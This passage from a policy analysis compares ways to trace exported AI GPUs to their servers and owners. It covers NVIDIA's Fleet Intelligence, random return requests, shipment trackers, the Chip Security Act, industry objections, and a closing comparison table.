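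Comparing two reports from different dates would reveal that a GPU had been replaced, even if the technician never recorded it. So the software could keep the link current, which no factory record can do. If a GPU had been in the service in Malaysia before it turned up in Shanghai, its old entry would also help trace it by giving its last known server and the date that server left.

NVIDIA's *Reports* describes a version of the report that the company signs, so an auditor can check that nobody has edited it. But the signature can't prove that the report covers every server, because the operator chooses which machines to enrol and can withdraw them later. NVIDIA's *Usage* lists retirement as one reason to withdraw a machine, and a withdrawn machine sends no more data. An auditor would need the sales ledger to identify servers that never joined, and evidence of disposal for those that left.

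The location data also needs care. The operator's own software supplies the labels that group machines by site, according to NVIDIA's *Inventory*. The report has separate fields for latitude and longitude, but *Inventory* doesn't explain how the service fills them in. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, citing Reuters, reported that the software estimates location by timing messages between the customer's systems and NVIDIA's servers, and is about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation. That may be enough to tell Malaysia from China when everyone is honest, but an auditor couldn't use it to tell which of two neighbouring data centres has the chip.

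In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to sign up for NVIDIA's tracking software to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. The software remained voluntary for everyone else, and NVIDIA didn't automatically receive location data from every customer who used it.

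On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. This is meant to let them prove the identity and location of their GPUs when BIS audits them. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that NVIDIA hasn't announced when the requirement starts, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA will continue physical checks at customers' sites.

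The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. If tens of millions are in use, that is about 0.5% or less. The new requirement should increase coverage, but it applies to neoclouds, and some of the known cases involved other kinds of company. Flying Tiger Tech, for example, had declared itself an end user, so the rule might not have applied to it.

### Random return requests

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS or an accredited auditor pick serial numbers from the registry at random and tell the owners to ship those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check each chip against the records and send it back. The short deadline makes it likely that the chip was already in the country when the request arrived.

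The owner has to know which server contains the chip, so a request also tests the owner's inventory. Finding the server should be easy if the servers are running and an administrator can search them by serial number. An honest owner with poor records and some machines switched off could miss a 24-hour deadline, so BIS would need to follow up on a late response before drawing any conclusion.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be small, because data centres already replace failed chips and requests would add only a small fraction to that work. The size of that fraction depends on how many chips the owner has. As in a warehouse inspection, BIS needs to check 59 randomly chosen chips for a 95% chance of exposing an owner who has diverted 5% of its chips, almost regardless of the total. At Delta's rate, 59 requests would add 13% to the yearly replacements of a company with 100,000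 GPUs. For a company with 2,000, 59 requests would be more than six times the normal number of yearly replacements. If BIS sent that company one request a year instead, the company would have a 95% chance of passing even if it had diverted 5% of its chips.

The scheme is harder to carry out with newer hardware. To send in one soldered GPU from a GB300 rack, the owner has to remove a board with two GPUs or a tray with four. Fifty-nine requests could take as many as 236 GPUs out of use. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS keep spare chips to lend to owners while theirs are away, but for these racks it would have to lend boards or trays. At $50,000 per GPU, ten spare trays would cost at least $2 million.

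The embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, since an owner might send a replica or a different chip with a false label. They would probably also need test equipment, because a bare module can't start without a baseboard, power and cooling. To limit the cost, Avellar and Grunewald would begin in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. For rack-scale systems, sending an inspector to watch the named GPU attest would make more sense than shipping it to an embassy.

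### Trackers in server shipments

The period between the factory and the data centre is the hardest to cover with any of these methods. Reuters reported in August 2025, citing unnamed people, that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some AI server shipments they considered at high risk of diversion.

A tracker works without power to the GPUs or cooperation from the buyer, but it follows only the object it is attached to. A tracker on the packaging stops being useful when somebody repacks the server, as Company-1 allegedly arranged in the Supermicro case, and one on the chassis doesn't follow a baseboard that somebody removes. Even a perfect track shows only where one shipment went, so investigators also need the builder's parts list to know which accelerators were in it.

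Trackers therefore suit investigators who already suspect a buyer. The devices should cost little compared with a $400,000 server, but someone has to place them, monitor them and act on what they show. If trackers were used on every shipment, honest customers might object to finding a government's device in their machines.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Republican Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

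The Senate later added the Act to its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, Congress's annual defence bill. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers without endorsing them. But the Act's supporters present it as part of the president's programme. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, Representative John Moolenaar argues that the Act advances Trump's AI Action Plan.

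Eastland reported that, in early December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to include the Act in the final defence bill. The Act was then likely to become law, but both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it.

The May 2025 version of the bill, Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require every covered product "to be outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before export. House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from that July, replaced "outfitted with" with "secured by" and extended the deadline to a year. The new wording matters for tracing because a product "outfitted with" a mechanism presumably has it inside, while one "secured by" a mechanism could rely on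 something outside, such as an audit.

A June 2026 amendment, published by the House Rules Committee, allows the Secretary to vary the mechanisms by region and company, and gives 270 days to propose rules. By December, according to Eastland, the Act was set to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism".

Descriptions of the Act differ on who must comply. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it, describes a duty on chip manufacturers. So does The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters explainer, which adds that chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users. But the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), an analysis of the committee's version, describes a duty on exporters, who might meet it with on-site audits, signed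 legal statements or location trackers.

The best reading is that the Act protects the chip, places the main duty on whoever exports it, and lets BIS decide whether a server-level record is good enough. If NVIDIA sells a baseboard to an integrator in Taiwan and the integrator sends the finished server to Malaysia, both companies may have duties at different stages. BIS could require the chips to respond to location checks, or it could accept an inventory of server serial numbers, which could still match after a buyer removed the GPUs. The words "inventory monitoring" don't settle which kind of check is required, so the Act could become law without requiring anyone to record which chips are in which server.

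A less noticed part of the committee's version, which could help more with tracing, would require companies that produce, sell or transfer advanced chips without needing a licence to give the Commerce Department information when it asks. The Congressional Budget Office expects companies to have this information readily available and the total cost to be below $214 million a year, the threshold in federal law for a costly mandate on business. If BIS used this power to request build records, it could see the links between chips and servers that integrators now keep private.

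The Congressional Budget Office estimates that BIS itself would need the equivalent of ten extra full-time employees and $12 million over 2026 to 2031. That might pay for people to write rules and process licences, but it wouldn't pay for many data centre inspections.

### Objections and replies

Companies worry that tracking will expose commercial secrets. A full registry would list every server builder's customers and production volumes, and participants in NIST's workshop were already reluctant to share such data. BIS could keep a registry confidential, as it does export filings, but one leak could expose the whole industry's data. A more modest option is to leave the build records with the integrators and require them to answer within a few days when BIS asks about a particular chip or server. BIS could usually identify the right integrator from NVIDIA's sales ledger. This avoids a central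 list of servers, but it fails if the integrator has gone out of business or deleted the record, so BIS would also have to set a minimum retention period.

Scher and Thiergart point out that a location check might disclose only a chip's general location, and inspectors wouldn't need to enter the building. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how busy the GPUs are and how much power they use. A cloud company may not want its main supplier to have that information. NVIDIA says customers manage the data and can customise it. Greater customer control helps with privacy but makes the data less reliable for a government.

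Another objection is that a tracking system could be a security risk, because an attacker might exploit the software or the maker might use it to interfere with a customer's machines. NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence only observes and can't act as a backdoor or a kill switch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. It has also made the program on the customer's server open source, so customers can check what it does. They can't check NVIDIA's cloud service in the same way, and an attacker who broke into it might learn where many valuable chips are. Location checks in firmware would need their own review, because NVIDIA's assurances about a read-only program on the server don't automatically apply to code that runs on the chip.

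Integrators could reasonably complain that they would do much of the work. Most large ones probably scan the parts already, so their extra work would be converting the data to a common format and sending it. Small resellers that install a few GPUs by hand have no scanning system, and theirs are the records BIS most needs. A simple web form for serial numbers would be enough for them. The Chip Security Act could shift work to the chipmaker if BIS chose location checks.

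Foreign jurisdiction is the hardest objection to answer. US export law applies to the chips wherever they go, but BIS can't easily compel a Malaysian reseller to update a registry or share its records. Governments and sellers can partly get around this by setting conditions before the sale. NVIDIA can refuse to supply a neocloud that won't install its software, and BIS can refuse a licence to an exporter whose customer won't accept checks. This pressure weakens with each resale, because a third owner may never need anything from NVIDIA or BIS again. Location checks would still work for that owner if the chip stayed connected, but an owner with something to hide could disconnect it. BIS would at least know from the missed checks which chip to look for, provided somebody had recorded who bought it.

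### What each proposal repairs

The table shows how each proposal, if it worked as intended, would deal with the three ways a trace can fail.

| Proposal | Nobody recorded the link | The investigator can't see the link | The link is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and owners | Doesn't repair it; gives the owner instead | BIS sees the owner but not the server | Swaps within one company do no harm; unreported sales do |
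| Registry that also lists servers | Repairs it if integrators report | Repairs it for BIS | Repairs it if owners report every swap |
| Location by response time | Bypasses it for running chips | Bypasses it if the operator allows the check | Bypasses it, since each check is new |
| Fleet Intelligence | Repairs it for enrolled servers | Repairs it if the operator or NVIDIA shares the report | Repairs it while the server stays enrolled |
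| Random return requests | Doesn't repair it | Makes the owner find the chip, without revealing the rest of the record | Exposes some errors in the owner's inventory |
| Shipment trackers | Don't repair it | Show one shipment's route without its parts list | Show movements only while the tracker stays with the goods |
| Chip Security Act | Depends on whether BIS requires chip-level records | May repair it, if BIS can request build records | Depends on whether BIS requires updates or repeated checks |
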